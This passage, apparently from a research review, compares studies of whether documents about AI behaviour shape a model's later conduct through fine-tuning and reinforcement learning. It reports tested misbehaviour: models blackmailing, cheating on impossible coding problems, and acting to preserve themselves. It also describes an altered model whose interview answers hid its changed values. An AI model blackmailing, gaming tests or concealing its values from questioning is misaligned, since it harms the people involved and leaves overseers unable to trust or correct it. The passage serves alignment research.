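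The altered Charter model could still state the rules, and its answers in conversation favored them over profit about as often as before, so an interview would not have revealed the change. In a smaller Gemma 4 model, reinforcement learning also weakened the Charter documents' effect on the model's choices. After supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments, the documents raised Charter-following by 34 percentage points. They raised it by only 8 points when reinforcement learning on similar assignments replaced the supervised fine-tuning and the model answered without reasoning first. When the model did reason first, it sometimes quoted the Charter and still picked the cheapest crew.

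Fine-tuning can also weaken what a model has learned without contradicting it. Baines and colleagues used documents to teach GLM-4.5-Air eight rules of an imaginary programming language, then fine-tuned it on programs that needed only four of them. Its use of those four rose from 76% to 91%, while its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. This is closer to the drift that the final version of *Alignment Pretraining* did not find. But this fine-tuning trained the model to write programs in the language the unused rules belonged to, whereas Geodesic's Python problems were unrelated to how an AI should behave.

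The group also retested *Model Spec Midtraining*, using the models that Li and colleagues had released. It measured a rate of 11% for Qwen3 with the documents and 14% without them, a smaller advantage than the published 7% suggests. It replicated the large advantage in Qwen2.5. The documents considerably slowed the damage from fine-tuning conversations that contradicted the spec, but did not prevent it. When 2% of the conversations contradicted the spec, the rate for Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, and reached 65% without them. When 20% did, the rate reached 67% even with the documents, the same as in the original model.

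The cheese experiment gave a less consistent result on other models. If documents change what a model learns from fine-tuning, the two together should do more than the sum of their separate effects. If *T* is how strongly a model shows the intended value, then

$$T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{fine-tuning}}-T_{\text{documents}}+T_{\text{neither}}>0$$

Baines and colleagues calculated this for affordability and for pro-American values in each of six models. It was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in the other five.

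### Where the designs differ

The table compares the four main studies of documents about AI behaviour.

| | *Alignment Pretraining* | OpenAI | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | AIs that choose well or badly | The same collection | Discussions of a spec about self-preservation | Claude's constitution, and stories about good AIs |
| Amount | 0.5 to 5.5 billion tokens | 340 million | 41 million | 14 million in a small test of stories, more in the best mixture |
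| Stage | Throughout, or late | After pretraining | Before alignment fine-tuning | Before conversational fine-tuning |
| Later training | Ordinary post-training with some safety data | Reasoning, with no safety data | Conversations that follow the spec | General conversations; in one test, also reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
| Tests | Two-choice questions | Questions, conversation, agents | Agents | Agents, and questions about the constitution |
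| Effect of the documents | Large, and partly lasting | Clear only on similar questions | Large in one model, smaller in the other | Large, and lasting |

The results of OpenAI and *Alignment Pretraining* differ less than their conclusions do. Both found an effect on the same questions, and only OpenAI tested agents. However, OpenAI's result for agents conflicts with the two Anthropic studies.

The amount of text is unlikely to explain it. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Li and colleagues used about an eighth as many. The content is a more likely explanation, because a model may learn little about its own conduct from reading that a fictional monitor called Astra was honest. A spec describes how the model itself should behave and gives reasons that apply beyond any one story.

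Later training is an equally plausible explanation. The conversations that followed the spec trained the Qwen models to apply what the documents described, and the documents had far less effect without them. OpenAI's model had no such training. But Kutasov and colleagues got a large drop in blackmail when the documents were followed by mostly general conversations, so training on conversations that apply the same principles is not essential in every case.

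The tests differ as well. The spec for the Qwen models discussed self-preservation, and the tests gave the models chances to preserve themselves. None of OpenAI's documents was as closely related to its test of whether models cheat on an impossible coding problem. Reinforcement learning on code may affect that behavior more than anything a model has read about AI. Blackmail was the one temptation that OpenAI and Anthropic both tested, and documents about good AIs helped in both cases. Part of the conflict may therefore come from averaging over different tests.

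### Persistence and generalization

A developer wants the effect of the documents to persist through later training and to generalize to situations unlike those in the documents. An effect can do either without the other. To measure persistence and generalization separately, researchers need to test models trained with and without the documents in both familiar and new situations, before and after the later training.

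*Alignment Pretraining* provides all four comparisons for documents about good AIs that came after midtraining. The figures are percentage-point reductions in harmful choices relative to the model with no added documents.

| Questions | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| With matching documents | 43.8 | 19.7 |
| From the textbook | 39.0 | 16.6 |

Reading across gives persistence, which was 45% for the first kind of question and 43% for the second. Reading down gives generalization, which was 89% before post-training and 84% after it. The effect shrank by more than half during post-training but by much less from one set of questions to the other. Those sets were very similar, though, so the high generalization figures are only weak evidence of generalization to agents.

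OpenAI's agentic result fills only the bottom right cell of such a table, so it can't show whether the documents influenced the model's behavior as an agent until reinforcement learning removed the effect, or never influenced it. OpenAI says the effects tend to disappear with reasoning training, but a difference survived on Geodesic's questions, which suggests that the effect never generalized to agentic behavior. The "before" column is hard to fill because a model that has just finished midtraining can't yet use tools.

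*Model Spec Midtraining* mainly studies generalization from simple conversations to agents. It tested the models right after fine-tuning and did not put them through long reinforcement learning afterwards. *Teaching Claude Why* tested whether good behaviour on agentic tasks persisted through reinforcement learning, but only under training that also favoured good behaviour.

Baines and colleagues found weakness on both counts. To test generalization, they taught models all seven clauses of the Charter through documents, then fine-tuned them on examples that needed only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model did so 37% of the time, compared with 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses but didn't show clerks applying them. That drop matters because developers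 most need generalization for situations they cannot demonstrate.

### An experiment to settle the disagreement

One experiment could distinguish between the explanations for the conflict. Researchers would train three copies of one pretrained model, one on Geodesic's scenarios, one on the spec documents and one on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. They would then make two versions of each copy. One version would go straight to OpenAI's reasoning training, and the other would first be trained on conversations that follow the spec. Researchers would run the same tests on all six models at several points during the reinforcement learning, including the blackmail scenario and the impossible coding problems.

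If the spec documents reduced harmful actions after reasoning training alone and the scenarios did not, the difference in content would explain the conflict. If both kinds of document helped only the models that had also learned from the conversations, the lack of that training would explain it. If the documents helped most of the models on blackmail but none on coding, that would suggest the conflict came from the choice of tests. Testing the models before and during reinforcement learning would show whether an effect missing at the end had been present at the start.

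The experiment would need several training runs of each model, because most of these studies trained each version only once or a few times. It should also include varying amounts of contradictory examples, to distinguish resistance to further training from a stronger starting point.

### The cost of a lasting mistake

Making a value persistent helps only if the value is right. A spec can contain a bad rule, or documents can teach a motive their writers did not intend. The late documents about bad AIs show that such a mistake can survive millions of ordinary training examples.

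Let *p* be the chance that the value is mistaken and *d* the chance that the developer notices and corrects the mistake in time. If a lasting good value brings a benefit *B* and a lasting bad one does harm *H*, then persistence pays on average when

$$(1-p)B>p(1-d)H$$

This leaves out the downsides of the correction. If the harm would be nine times the benefit and the developer could not detect any mistakes, *p* would have to be below 10%. At the same ratio, a developer with a 20% chance of being wrong would need to catch more than 56% of its mistakes.

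A mistake the developer has noticed may be cheap to correct. Geodesic's late documents took up half of a billion-token stage, about 0.1% of all the training text, and changed the harmful-choice rate by tens of percentage points. A developer who has kept the model from before that stage can replace the documents and repeat the post-training. If the mistake runs through all of pretraining, starting again costs about $35,000 for a model like Geodesic's and vastly more for a commercial one. Copies that customers have already downloaded would still have the mistake.

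Because a few examples can override what a model learned from documents, corrective examples could remove a bad value, but contradictory ones can also remove a good one. Gradient descent works the same way in both cases. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, Charter-following was easier to remove than profit-seeking. Training on 164 examples almost eliminated Charter-following, while the same number pointing the other way left the profit model choosing the cheapest crew nearly half the time. The researchers note that pretraining had probably already given models some inclination towards profit. A mistaken value that agrees with the pretraining text may therefore be harder to remove than a good value that goes against it.

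Detecting a mistaken value is the harder problem. The profit model and the Charter model made the same choices on fine-tuning examples that suited both motives, much as flies with different genes had the same wings until Waddington heated them. A developer checking performance on such examples would have found nothing wrong with either model. Asking a model about its values can also mislead, as the altered Charter model shows. To find a mistaken value, developers have to test models in situations where it and the intended value would lead to different actions, and they can design such tests only for mistakes they have thought of.
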